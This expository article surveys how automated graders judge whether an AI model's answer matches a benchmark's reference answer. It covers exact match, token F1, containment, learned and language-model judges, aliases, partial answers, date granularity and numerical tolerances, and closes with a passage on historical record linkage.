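# Answer-equivalence errors in automated graders and their effect on AI safety and knowledge evaluations

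## How automated graders compare answers

An automated grader is a program or language model that marks an AI model's test answers. Many of these tests, called benchmarks, pair each question with a reference answer that the benchmark's makers recorded as correct. The model under test writes a candidate answer, and the grader decides whether the two count as the same answer to the question, which researchers call answer equivalence. A benchmark can have thousands of questions and be used to test dozens of models, so people read few of the answers, and the published scores come from the grader's decisions. Developers and safety researchers rely on those scores to judge how much a model knows, how often it invents facts, or whether it could help someone do harm, so systematic errors in judging equivalence bias their conclusions.

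SimpleQA is an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a question about which Dutch player scored from open play when the Netherlands met Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is "Wout Weghorst". Suppose a model replies "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game". The grader takes the question, the reference and this candidate answer, and returns a mark, which a program adds to the model's total. The reply is right, but a program that only compares strings of characters would not match it to the reference, because the reply has ten words and the reference has two.

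### The set of correct answers

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines grading as a question of set membership. S is the set of all finite texts a model could output, and A_Q is the subset of S that contains every correct answer to question Q. The grader must decide whether a response R belongs to A_Q. If A_Q had only one member, the grader could simply compare strings. But for the World Cup question, A_Q contains the full name, the surname alone, and every true sentence that gives the name, with or without the minutes of the goals. Nobody can list all of these, so benchmark makers record one or a handful, and the grader has to recognize the others.

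Careful wording of a question reduces the number of correct answers. SimpleQA did not allow a question to ask simply where Barack and Michelle Obama met, since "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. The question had to specify "which city" or "which company". Even when only one fact is correct, though, it can still be stated in different ways.

A benchmark's list of accepted answers can leave out many other names for the same answer. *What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021) added these aliases to three benchmarks. The average number of accepted answers per question rose from 1.74 to 13.04 in Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, and from 1 to 14.03 in the quiz benchmark TriviaQA. One Natural Questions item had listed only "Timothy Donald Cook" as Apple's chief executive, so "Tim Cook" counted as wrong. The longer lists are still far from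 complete, because they contain names but not sentences, and the alias database had entries for only about 72% of the original Natural Questions answers.

### Graders that compare strings

Exact match is the oldest method still in wide use. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark whose scoring rules many later ones copied, counts an answer as correct if it equals any of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. The usual code, which *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) includes, first normalises the text by converting it to lower case, deleting punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and collapsing repeated spaces. If the reference is "Wout Weghorst", the answer "Wout Weghorst." then matches, but "Weghorst" does not.

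Normalisation is crude, so answers with trivial differences can still fail to match. Deleting the apostrophe turns "Napoleon's" into "napoleons", which does not match "napoleon". *Quasar* (2017) reports that its human testers lost marks for typing "0" where the reference had "zero". On SQuAD, only 77.0% of one person's answers exactly matched reference answers from other people. The mismatches were mostly due to differences like "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

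Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words, and benchmarks still report it, as *BOS Summary* (2026) does. After the same normalisation, precision P is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the candidate, and recall R is the number of shared words divided by the number in the reference. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and where a question has several references, the candidate gets the highest score against any of them. For the Weghorst sentence, two of the candidate's ten words are in the reference, so P = 0.2. Both of the reference's words are in the candidate, so R = 1. That gives F1 = 0.4/1.2, or 0.33. The model answered correctly and received a third of the credit, because it wrote a sentence.

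F1 can also give a wrong answer a high score, which is worse than giving a correct answer a low one. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) point out that "P is not equal to NP" scores above 0.8 against the reference "NP is not equal to co-NP", though it is a different mathematical claim. No F1 threshold can fix the method, because a correct answer and an incorrect one can get the same score. In *PEDANTS*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) give an example of each that scores 0.5. "Joseph Biden" is correct when the reference is "Joe Biden". For a question about when Biden took office, "2021" is incorrect under the quiz rules they adopt when the reference is "Jan 20, 2021".

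Containment checks only whether a reference appears somewhere in the candidate. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used it for chatbots, whose long replies almost never match a short reference exactly. The Weghorst sentence passes this test. But an inserted word can make a correct answer fail, because "Lionel Andrés Messi" does not contain the string "Lionel Messi". A candidate that names both the right player and a wrong one also passes.

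### Graders that compare meanings

A trained equivalence model learns from human judgments about pairs of answers. Bulian and colleagues defined a candidate answer as equivalent to the reference if, given the question, it contains at least the same relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous. Under this definition, a fuller answer can replace a shorter one even when the shorter one can't replace it, whereas token F1 gives the same score in both directions. Equivalence also depends on the question. For example, "secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers" only if the question asks what kind of teachers. The team collected human ratings based on this definition and trained BEM, a small language model, on 9,090 of them. BEM takes the candidate, the reference and the question and outputs an equivalence score.

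PEDANTS, Li and colleagues' grader, is cheaper to run and easier to inspect. It first predicts the type of question (who, when, where and so on) and which of seven rules, adapted from quiz competitions, applies to the pair. A simple statistical classifier then combines those predictions with the word-overlap scores. PEDANTS can therefore apply a near-exact standard to dates and a looser one to people's names, as the two Biden cases require.

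Answer matching uses a general-purpose language model to compare answers. The model receives the question, the reference answer, the candidate answer and written instructions, then grades the candidate. Wang and colleagues' prompt is a single yes-or-no question, while SimpleQA's includes more than a page of worked examples. These instructions define equivalence, and anyone can rewrite them, so two groups can run the same questions on the same model and apply different standards without noticing.

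In reference-free judging, the language model must decide whether an answer is correct without seeing a reference. In *VerifyBench* (2025), for example, it receives only a mathematics problem and a solution. Chandak and colleagues stress that this differs from answer matching, which compares R with one known member of A_Q. A reference-free judge has to test directly whether R belongs to A_Q, which for a factual question requires knowing the answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) had a judge mark the same 500 pairs under several conditions. Its accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, was 0.919 with the reference and 0.645 with neither the reference nor any background facts. Some of that gap arises because correct answers in this test repeat the reference, so a judge that has the reference can identify them by comparison.

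A reference answer does not always help a grader. Chandak and colleagues note that if the task is to draw a graph that contains a loop, checking for a loop is easier than deciding whether the drawing is the same graph as the reference. Summaries raise a similar problem because a text can have many acceptable summaries. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found that giving the judge a reference summary made it flag more correct sentences as errors, though the effect was statistically clear under only one of the paper's two scoring methods.

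Longer answers often have no single reference, so some benchmarks grade them with a rubric. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, gives each conversation a list of criteria, each worth positive or negative points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. The grading prompt, which *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) and *JHealthBench-L* (2026) both reuse, handles one criterion per call and asks for true or false. Each call is a small equivalence test in which the criterion replaces the reference, and the grader decides whether the response, in whatever words, does what the criterion describes. If a criterion has several parts, the response must meet all of them, so a response that meets two of three gets the same "false" as one that meets none. Criteria with negative points describe something undesirable, and "true" means that the response did it. A grader that instead marks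 whether the response is good will reverse the mark.

### Three answers, four graders

The table marks three candidate answers to the World Cup question, with "Wout Weghorst" as the reference.

| Candidate answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment | Answer matching with SimpleQA's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game | incorrect | 0.33 | correct | correct |
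| Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst | incorrect | 0.50 | correct | incorrect |
| Weghorst | incorrect | 0.67 | incorrect | correct |

With a pass mark of 0.5, token F1 rejects the true sentence and accepts the answer that credits van Dijk with a goal. Each column then gives a different set of marks, and only answer matching agrees with an ordinary reader on all three answers. Wei and colleagues publish the first two marks in the last column as examples. The mark for "Weghorst" is inferred from their instructions, which accept "Michelle" for Michelle Obama. A reference-free judge would have to recall the match, and would accept the second answer if it wrongly recalled a van Dijk goal.

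### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

SimpleQA's grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A correct answer fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. An incorrect answer contradicts the reference, even if it hedges. An answer counts as not attempted if it does not fully give the reference but does not contradict it either, as with "I don't know". This third mark separates admissions of ignorance from made-up answers. The benchmark therefore reports both the share of all questions answered correctly and the share correct among those attempted. In Wei and colleagues' results, GPT-4o led Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the first figure, 38.2% to 28.9%. Claude led on the second, 44.5% to 38.0%, because it declined about a third of the questions and GPT-4o declined almost none.

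The difference between "incorrect" and "not attempted" is small. For a question about the names of Barack Obama's two children, SimpleQA's instructions list the bare answer "Malia" as incorrect, but list an answer that gives Malia and admits to not knowing the other name as not attempted. Yet the bare answer contradicts nothing, so the written definition would seem to make it a non-attempt as well. *Cortex* (2026) uses a shorter prompt for SimpleQA that classes incomplete answers as "incorrect". Moving an answer between these two categories changes the share correct among attempts but not the overall share of correct answers.

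### Counting a grader's errors

A grader can fail in two ways. A false rejection is a correct answer that it marks wrong, and a false acceptance is a wrong answer that it marks correct. To count them, researchers have careful humans mark some of the same answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions about statutes, did this for a language-model grader that had marked GPT-4o's answers. Scaled to 1,000 answers, the counts are:

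| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 612 | 9 (false acceptances) |
| Grader: incorrect | 108 (false rejections) | 271 |

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader marks correct, here 612 of 720, or 0.85. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong, here 271 of 280, or 0.97. Both terms come from medical testing, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies them to language models. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.82. This equals the share of correct answers marked correct minus the share of wrong answers marked correct. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and an uninformative one has a J of 0.

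Plain agreement with humans, 88.3% here, is a worse measure than J because it depends on how many of the answers were correct. A program that marked everything correct would agree with the humans on 72% of these answers, even though its J would be 0. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is J on another scale.

All of these figures depend on the rules the human markers followed as well as on the grader. In the legal test, some of the false rejections were answers that the humans accepted as true but underspecified. The annotators for *Judging the Judges* (2024) were told to do the opposite and mark "December" wrong if the reference is "December 20". If the legal team had used that rule, the same grader would have had a higher measured sensitivity.

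### Grader error and reference error

Sometimes the error is in the reference answer, which may be false, out of date, or missing a second fact that answers the question equally well. SimpleQA's developers found such a case in a question about John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which the Pacific National Exhibition showed in both 2014 and 2015. A grader that marks "2014" wrong because the reference answer is "2015" is working correctly. However, a grader should recognise "Tim Cook" as Timothy Donald Cook even if the reference doesn't list that alias.

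People confuse grader errors with faulty reference answers because both cause right answers to be marked incorrect. Telling them apart requires looking up the facts. Wei and colleagues did this for the 56 answers that a grader marked incorrect after a third person answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions. Fifteen were grader errors. In 13 cases, the person had answered incompletely or misread a source. The other 28 revealed faults in the questions or reference answers. Blaming the grader for all 56 would have overstated its false rejections almost fourfold. The check did not cover the 944 answers that the grader accepted, so it gives no count of false acceptances.

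Language models further blur the distinction between matching the reference and being correct, because they bring their own knowledge to the comparison. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced references with wrong ones and told the graders to mark against them. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy as a grader fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The graders often rejected candidate answers that plainly matched the new reference. These rejections were errors because the graders had been told to follow the reference. In a real benchmark with a false reference, the same behavior would sometimes produce the factually right mark, but an audit that took the reference as true would record it as a mistake.

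Many answers can change label depending on whether they are judged against a reference answer or against the facts. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) re-marked a sample of answers from Wang and colleagues' dataset, whose human labels record whether each answer agrees with the reference. The new annotators saw only the question and the answer, and looked up the facts. Feng, Zhang and Chen estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers labeled incorrect in the dataset are factually correct, while about 4% of those labeled correct are factually wrong.

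## Aliases, partial answers and differences in detail

People who check answers against the facts accept many that string comparison rejects, and sorting those answers shows where the comparison fails. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, using 12 question-answering systems and 301 questions from Natural Questions. The systems gave 1,490 different answers. Two of the researchers judged each answer without knowing which system had written it or whether it was the reference answer, and a third annotator settled the 202 disagreements. In total, the annotators accepted 493 answers that exact match had marked wrong. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

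| Why exact match failed | Answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, other words | about 248 (50.3%) | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| List-style question | about 102 (20.6%) | The US Postal Service is a government monopoly, but the reference list omits it |
| Different level of detail | about 74 (15.0%) | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" |
| Ambiguous question or false reference | about 69 (14%) | The reference gives "K'iche" as Mexico's largest ethnic group |

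The newest of these now-outdated systems, InstructGPT (a forerunner of ChatGPT), lost the most from exact match because it answered in sentences. Without worked examples in its prompt, it scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment, while an older system that copied short phrases from Wikipedia scored 45.9% and 58.8%.

Graders that compare meanings recovered most of the 493 answers, but the trained equivalence model BEM rejected 217 of them and GPT-4 rejected 137. Both handled rewording and differences in detail fairly well. They did worse on list-style questions, where rejections made up 14% of the 493 answers for BEM and over 10% for GPT-4.

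### Aliases and other written forms

Two names for the same thing may have no words in common. Natural Questions records "Peking" as a former name of Beijing, so exact match rejects "Jicheng", an older name for the city. Normalisation cannot fix this, because nothing in the spelling of the two names shows that they refer to the same place.

The obvious remedy is to look up the aliases. Si and colleagues searched for each reference answer in Freebase, a large database of facts about people, places and things, and added every alias they found. For "Sun Life Stadium", they added "Joe Robbie Stadium", "Pro Player Park", "Land Shark Stadium" and others. For TriviaQA, they used Wikipedia aliases already released with the benchmark. They then graded the same answers by exact match against both the original and expanded lists.

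| Benchmark | Original references | With aliases |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.9% | 36.4% |
| TriviaQA | 49.9% | 54.7% |
| SQuAD | 18.9% | 19.6% |

TriviaQA gained the most because 93% of its answers are named entities, such as people or places. SQuAD gained little, and Freebase had entries for only 32% of SQuAD's reference answers. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, aliases from Freebase raised the score by 2.4 points and aliases from Wikipedia by 4.8.

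Adding aliases can never lower a score, so a higher score doesn't show that the aliases are correct. The team therefore read 50 answers per benchmark that had changed from wrong to correct, and agreed with 145 of the 150 changes. This check covered only aliases that the tested systems produced, so the list may still contain bad aliases that would be marked correct if another model gave them as answers.

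Bad aliases were more common when the team used the long lists to find extra training passages. Of 50 added SQuAD examples, 16 were wrong. For a question about which city in France the torch relay started at, the reference was "Paris", but the database listed "France", a related place, as an alias. Another question had the answer "3", and its alias "III" matched a passage about the "APG III system", an unrelated classification of plants.

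The most common fault was an alias that named the right thing but didn't answer the question. One question asked for the nickname of Everton football club. The reference answer was "the people's club", and the alias was "Everton F. C." Both are names for the club, but the alias isn't its nickname. An alias list only records different names for the same thing, so it can't establish that two names are equivalent answers to a particular question.

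Shared names cause false acceptances even when every alias is correct. If the reference is George W. Bush and the alias list includes "George Bush", a grader will also accept an answer that refers to his father. Removing the short form would make the grader reject correct answers that use it for the son. String comparison can't distinguish the two men, though the rest of the answer often makes clear which one is meant.

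Alias lists also don't help when a model answers in sentences. In *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain*, El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues (2024) asked small language models 8,920 questions about cases and legislation and marked the answers in three ways. The figures below show the share of attempted answers that each method marked correct when the prompt gave five examples and allowed the model to say "I don't know".

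| Model | Exact match | Any alias | Contains any alias |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaulLM, trained further on legal text | 35.6% | 73.2% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B, its parent model | 8.1% | 11.1% | 63.0% |

SaulLM mostly gave bare names, so accepting aliases doubled its score. Mistral answered in sentences, so it gained almost nothing until containment replaced matching. It ranked last of the eight models under the first two methods and third under the last. However, containment can accept wrong answers. Asked about the jurisdiction of the case *Rummel v. Estelle*, a model could reply that it applies to "the state of Louisiana, United States". This is false, but containment would accept it because it includes the reference answer, "United States". The team inspected such cases by hand and wrote rules to catch them. Some of the rise in the last column may still come from false acceptances that the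 rules missed.

Older benchmarks instead wrote the reference as a pattern that covers many spellings. Kamalloo and colleagues tested this with seven systems on 444 questions from a 2002 competition, and pattern matching gave scores 9.9 points below human judgment on average. On Natural Questions, exact match gave scores about 24 points below human judgment across the 12 systems. The comparison is rough because the questions and systems differ, but patterns clearly accept many trivial variations that exact match rejects. However, someone has to write the patterns, and each covers only the variations its writer thought of.

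In mathematics, aliases are mostly different ways of writing the same expression. Programs that check mathematical answers can parse formulas, but they still fail to recognize many aliases. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected 226,000 answers that one such program had rejected and had two language models mark them again. Both models judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The researchers read 200 of these and disagreed with the models on one. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in either the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then differences in notation, such as when one used an interval and the other an inequality.

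The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were actually correct. It is not the share of correct answers that the program rejected, which can't be calculated without knowing how many correct answers it accepted. Wrong rejections matter beyond benchmarks because developers also use these programs to reward models during training. In Xu and colleagues' training runs, about 20% of the answers were correct but earned no reward.

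TinyV is a small language model that rechecks answers the program rejects. This takes little compute, since the program still handles the easy matches. Because TinyV sees only rejected answers, it can change a mark from wrong to correct but can't undo a false acceptance. It can therefore raise the program's sensitivity, but its own mistakes can lower specificity.

### Partial answers and false extras

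Suppose the reference is "Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania" and the candidate answer is "Estonia, Latvia". The answer is correct if the question was "Name two Baltic states" but incomplete if it was "Name the three Baltic states". A metric that compares only the two strings gives the same score in both cases, which for token F1 is 0.8. The answer "Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland" gets 0.86, so on the first question a false answer outscores a correct one.

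The same thing happens when a grader compares sets and ignores wording altogether. Workman, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SpatialBench*, test whether AI agents can analyse biological data, and 18 of their 146 problems ask for a set of labels, such as the clusters that contain a given type of cell. The grader uses Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of labels in both sets by the number in either:

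$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The listed problems of this kind require a score of at least 0.5 to pass. If the reference has four labels, an agent that gives only two of them scores 2/4, and an agent that gives all four plus four wrong ones scores 4/8. Both pass, but a biologist would want to know whether an answer left out correct labels or included wrong ones. Reporting precision and recall separately would show this, but agents could not be ranked until someone decided how to weight the two numbers.

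Human graders also disagree about how to treat missing items. Kamalloo and colleagues accepted an answer to a list-style question if it matched at least one listed item. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to mark an answer wrong if the question specifies four people and the answer names only one. Some answers are hard to judge under any rule. Natural Questions credits the song "Tell Me Something Good" to "Rufus and Chaka Khan", and a system in the alias study answered "Rufus". Khan was the singer in the band Rufus, so the answer arguably leaves nobody out. Si and colleagues could not agree and labeled it debatable.

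The opposite problem is an answer that offers several candidates. Containment matching marks it correct if one of them matches the reference, while SimpleQA's instructions tell the grader to mark it incorrect, as in the van Dijk and Weghorst example. The grade should depend on whether the question has one answer, since naming two people is a hedge if only one scored but a fuller answer if both did.

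Correct answers with a false statement attached are the hardest to grade, because the standards conflict. Wang and colleagues told annotators to mark the direct answer and ignore any explanation. Under Bulian and colleagues' definition of equivalence, a misleading addition disqualifies the answer. A grader that accepts "Paris, which has been the capital since 1950" as the capital of France is right under the first rule but makes a false acceptance under the second.

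Long answers also make outright errors harder to catch. Kamalloo and colleagues examined 86 InstructGPT answers that people had judged incorrect and found that 47 contained claims that no source supported. One answer fluently described Jack Nicholson winning the 1975 Oscar for best actor, though he won the award in 1976. When used as graders, InstructGPT accepted 30 of the 47 answers, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9.

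Wang and colleagues reviewed 100 grading mistakes by hand for each of five systems' answers to Natural Questions. String matching mostly failed in the expected ways. For the one system that gave short answers, graded by exact match, 48% of the errors were partial matches such as "Leonardo" for "Leonardo da Vinci". For the four chatbots, graded by containment, the share was between 10% and 30%. GPT-3.5's mistakes as a grader were more varied.

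| Type of error | Reference | Candidate answer | Share of GPT-3.5's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Photosynthesis | "the photosynthetic process" | 16–52% |
| Synonym | Physician | "A medical practitioner" | 12–22% |
| Literal reading | Peacock | "Many birds have beautiful tails" | 4–21% |
| Overgeneralisation | Jane Austen | "An English author" | 6–17% |
| Misleading emphasis | Nitrogen | "Oxygen, which makes up about 78% of the atmosphere" | 2–7% |
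| No discernible reason | Prafulla Chandra Ghosh | Bidhan Chandra Roy | 8–19% |

Each range covers all five systems. The first two rows are false rejections and the last three are false acceptances. The literal-reading category is inconsistent, because its definition describes rejecting correct answers but its example describes accepting a wrong one. Overall, false rejections were over four times as common as false acceptances. GPT-3.5 accepted 94% of the correct answers from the system that averaged about five tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, but only 65% of those from Bing Chat, which averaged 50.

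A yes-or-no mark loses most of these distinctions. In *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (September 2026), Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, a team led from Sofia University, propose replacing it with eight classes, each defined by how the candidate answer relates to the reference answer and the question. They asked three models 1,000 questions each, and people sorted the answers into these classes.

| Class | Meaning | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
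|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Identical to the reference | 111 | 84 | 48 |
| Equivalent | Same meaning in other words | 268 | 232 | 296 |
| Alternative-correct | A different answer that is also right | 235 | 102 | 242 |
| Overinclusive-valid | Right, with true additions | 213 | 114 | 225 |
| Partial | Only some of the required information | 37 | 251 | 73 |
| Overinclusive-invalid | Right, with false additions | 6 | 7 | 16 |
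| Invalid | Wrong | 123 | 206 | 91 |
| Contradictory | Contradicts the reference or the question's premise | 6 | 3 | 8 |

About half of each model's answers are in the four middle classes, from alternative-correct to overinclusive-invalid. These answers neither restate the reference nor are simply wrong, so how a grader treats them can change a score by tens of points. The proportions will differ on other benchmarks. These questions came from multiple-choice tests with the options removed, which probably explains why so many have a second right answer. The prompt also asked for brief answers without elaboration, which would keep false additions rare.

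The rows run from best to worst, with the first three tied. Yotkova and colleagues use this order to test automatic scores. Of the 28 pairs of classes, 25 have a definite order, and a score fails on a pair if its average for the better class is no higher than its average for the worse one. Random guessing would fail on about 12 pairs. BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, three older measures based on shared words, failed on 14, 12 and 12. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words, failed on 11.

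Labeling answers with eight classes takes more work than with two. Each answer gets only one label, so an answer that omits an item and also adds a false one doesn't fit any class. Only one annotator labeled each answer, so there is no measure of how often two annotators would agree. The scheme ranks a partial answer above a complete answer with a false addition, which suits a test of hallucination better than a test of recall. Yotkova and colleagues accept that this order is a choice and invite others to reorder neighboring classes for their own purposes.

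### Dates and places

In a granularity mismatch, the more detailed answer implies the less detailed one, but not the reverse. Anyone born on August 4, 1961 was born in 1961, but someone born in 1961 could have any of 365 birthdays. The mismatch can be mistaken for a partial match because "1961" is part of "August 4, 1961".

Token F1 is symmetric, so it cannot distinguish an answer with extra detail from one with missing detail. A correct full date contains everything required when the reference is just the year, but the year alone is incomplete when the reference is the full date. In the second case, precision is 1 and recall is 1/3. In the first, those values are swapped, so F1 is 0.5 in both.

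A grader that checks only the direction can still accept an answer whose extra detail is false. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born. It replied "March 22, 1958", "May 19, 1958" and "August 15, 1958" on different attempts. The correct date is December 1, 1958. Each reply has the right year, so a grader whose reference is "1958" could accept all three, even though the day and month are wrong in each. A grader whose reference is the full date would reject all three and give no credit for the year.

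Whether a more specific answer implies a broader one also depends on the question. Someone born in Louisiana was also born in the United States, but a law whose jurisdiction is Louisiana does not have the United States as its jurisdiction. This is why El Hamdani and colleagues counted the answer about *Rummel v. Estelle* as false. A grader that accepts any place inside the reference place would grade birthplaces correctly but make errors on jurisdictions.

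A more specific answer must still identify the less specific reference. One question in Wang and colleagues' paper is where the greasers, a gang in the novel *The Outsiders*, live, and the reference is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". Their annotators rejected "the East Side of town", which is more specific but could be in any city. They accepted an answer that put the gang on the East Side and also set the story in Tulsa, Oklahoma. The written rules accept broad answers, such as "Canada" for a filming location or "1840s" for the date of a term's first use, unless the question calls for more precision.

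Yona and colleagues' remedy, GRANOLA, gives each question a list of reference answers, from most to least specific. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the list is "Westcliff-on-Sea", then "Essex", then "England". To build these lists for 12,452 questions, they took short descriptions of the people and places from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the language model PaLM 2-L to write less specific versions of each reference answer.

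The grader finds the finest level *i* that the candidate matches and reports two numbers. Accuracy is 1 for a match at any level and 0 otherwise. Informativeness is

$$e^{-\lambda (i-1)}$$

or 0 if nothing matches, where λ sets how fast credit falls. With λ = 0.5, "Westcliff-on-Sea" earns 1, "Essex" 0.61 and "England" 0.37. The direction is now explicit, since a coarse answer counts as correct but earns less than a fine one.

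The researchers marked PaLM 2-L's answers this way. Of these, 49.5% matched the ordinary reference, 5.6% matched only at a coarser level, and 44.9% didn't match at any level. They then scored the same answers against the ordinary reference alone, using BLEURT, a learned measure of how similar two texts are. The average score was 0.83 for answers that matched the reference, 0.28 for those that matched only at a coarser level, and 0.26 for wrong answers. A grader based on this score would have treated true but less specific answers almost the same as false ones.

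The 5.6% was small because the model nearly always gave a specific answer, even when it had little basis for one. The team also sampled several answers and had a language model state what they had in common, which turned the three dates for Bils into "1958". With this method, the gap between the ordinary score and the GRANOLA score rose to nearly 20 points. Grading against a single fine-grained reference therefore penalizes a model most when it gives only as much detail as it can support, which a hallucination test should encourage.

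GRANOLA has its own drawbacks. Coarse answers are easier to guess, and a model that sees a Russian-sounding name can say "Russia" without knowing anything about the person. About 30% of the names the team looked up matched several Wikidata entries, so the team took the entry with the lowest identification number and then filtered out descriptions that did not fit the question. In a check of 124 questions, every generated answer was true, but 6% of the examples had a trivial answer, such as "a music label" for the label that represents a singer, and 9% listed the levels of detail out of order. The lists add only answers coarser than the original reference, so a more detailed answer can still be marked wrong.

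Newer work tries to compute the direction instead of listing the levels. Yotkova and colleagues' score, CAP, first combines the question with each answer to make two statements. A small language model then estimates the probability that one statement implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. For statements *a* and *b*, the score in one direction is

$$D(a \to b) = P(\text{implies}) + 0.3\,P(\text{neither})$$

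and CAP combines the two directions, where *r* is the reference statement and *c* is the candidate:

$$\text{CAP} = 0.85\,D(r \to c) + 0.15\,D(c \to r)$$

CAP failed on only 4 of the 25 ordered pairs, far fewer than the older measures, but its weights favor partial answers over complete answers that add a true detail. It gives a weight of 0.85 to whether the reference implies the answer and 0.15 to whether the answer implies the reference. If the language model were always certain and right, a partial answer, which the reference implies, would score 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.3, or 0.90. A complete answer with a true addition implies the reference but does not follow from it, so it would score 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 1, or 0.41. In the human-labeled data, partial answers averaged 0.78 and fuller answers averaged 0.50. In the main test, CAP ranked the fuller answer first in only 16% of comparisons.

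The team had chosen those weights because they gave the best overall ordering on a separate sample. Under Bulian and colleagues' definition, the candidate must contain everything in the reference, and that direction gets 15% of the weight. CAP also works poorly when neither answer implies the other, as with "Mars" and "Jupiter", which may both be right answers to a question about planets. Alternative-correct answers averaged 0.32, less than the 0.38 average for right answers with a false addition.

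### Numerical tolerance

Numbers need a rule for how close is close enough. An absolute tolerance accepts a candidate *x* if it lies within a fixed distance *t* of the reference *r*, and a relative tolerance accepts it if the distance is within a fixed proportion *p* of the reference:

$$|x-r| \le t \qquad \text{or} \qquad |x-r| \le p\,|r|$$

Kamalloo and colleagues accepted "about 3.99 degrees" as a match for "3.97 degrees", a difference of 0.02 degrees, or 0.5%.

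An absolute tolerance makes sense only for the quantity it was set for. Workman and colleagues use absolute tolerances in 36 of their problems and set each one separately: ±0.1 for one measure of cluster enrichment, ±5 or ±10 for questions about the mix of cell types, and ±3,892 for a question about filtering cells. Setting each tolerance by hand takes expert time.

A relative tolerance adjusts to the size of the number, so one rule can serve for both a town's population and a country's. It fails when the size of the number isn't meaningful, as with years, where a tolerance of 1% on 1961 would accept any year from 1942 to 1980. The same tolerance allows an error of 0.2 degrees on a temperature of 20°C but 2.9 degrees if the benchmark records that temperature in kelvin. If the reference is zero, a relative tolerance accepts only zero. Percentages need particular care because "within 5%" of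 a 40% share could mean 38% to 42% or 35% to 45%.

Neither rule handles a difference in precision well. Kamalloo and colleagues also list "1524" and "the 16th century" as a pair that should match, and no measure of distance between numbers captures that match. Treating each answer as a range helps. The year 1524 lies between 1501 and 1600, so the year implies the century, but not the reverse. Rounding works the same way, since 3.97 rounds to 4, but "4" could stand for anything from 3.5 to 4.5.

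A grader with no tolerance can reject a correctly rounded result, as happened on CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce published research. A wide tolerance makes it easier to pass by guessing. For example, if the true share of a cell type is 45% and the tolerance is ±10 points, an agent that never opens the data and answers "half" will pass. SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, includes an accepted range in its numerical reference answers, so anyone can at least see how much error the grader allows.

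## How record linkage matches uncertain records

Statisticians faced a problem similar to answer equivalence long before anyone graded language models. A government may record a person's birth, marriage and death on separate cards with no shared number, so a researcher who wants to follow that person has to decide which cards belong together. This is hard because clerks misspell names and get ages wrong, and different people share a name. Record linkage methods make this decision by measuring how strongly each agreement or disagreement between cards counts for or against a match, which string comparison does not do.

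### Births and marriages in British Columbia

The first automatic method came from Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues (1959), in *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records*. They wanted to know whether families with hereditary disease had more or fewer children than others, so they had to link 34,138 births in British Columbia in 1955 to the parents' marriages, among 114,471 there from 1946 to 1955. About 10% of the links for live births and 25% of those for stillbirths had some discrepancy in the identifying details.

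*(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2022) reprints an example of a marriage record and a birth record that may describe the same couple. The husband's surname is Ayad on the marriage record and Ayot on the birth record, and the wife's initials are M. T. on one and B. T. on the other. Her surname, his initials and both birthplaces agree. Exact matching would reject the pair, though most people would guess that the records describe one couple. Looser rules could wrongly link different couples, for example when two brothers marry two sisters and both couples have the same pair of surnames.

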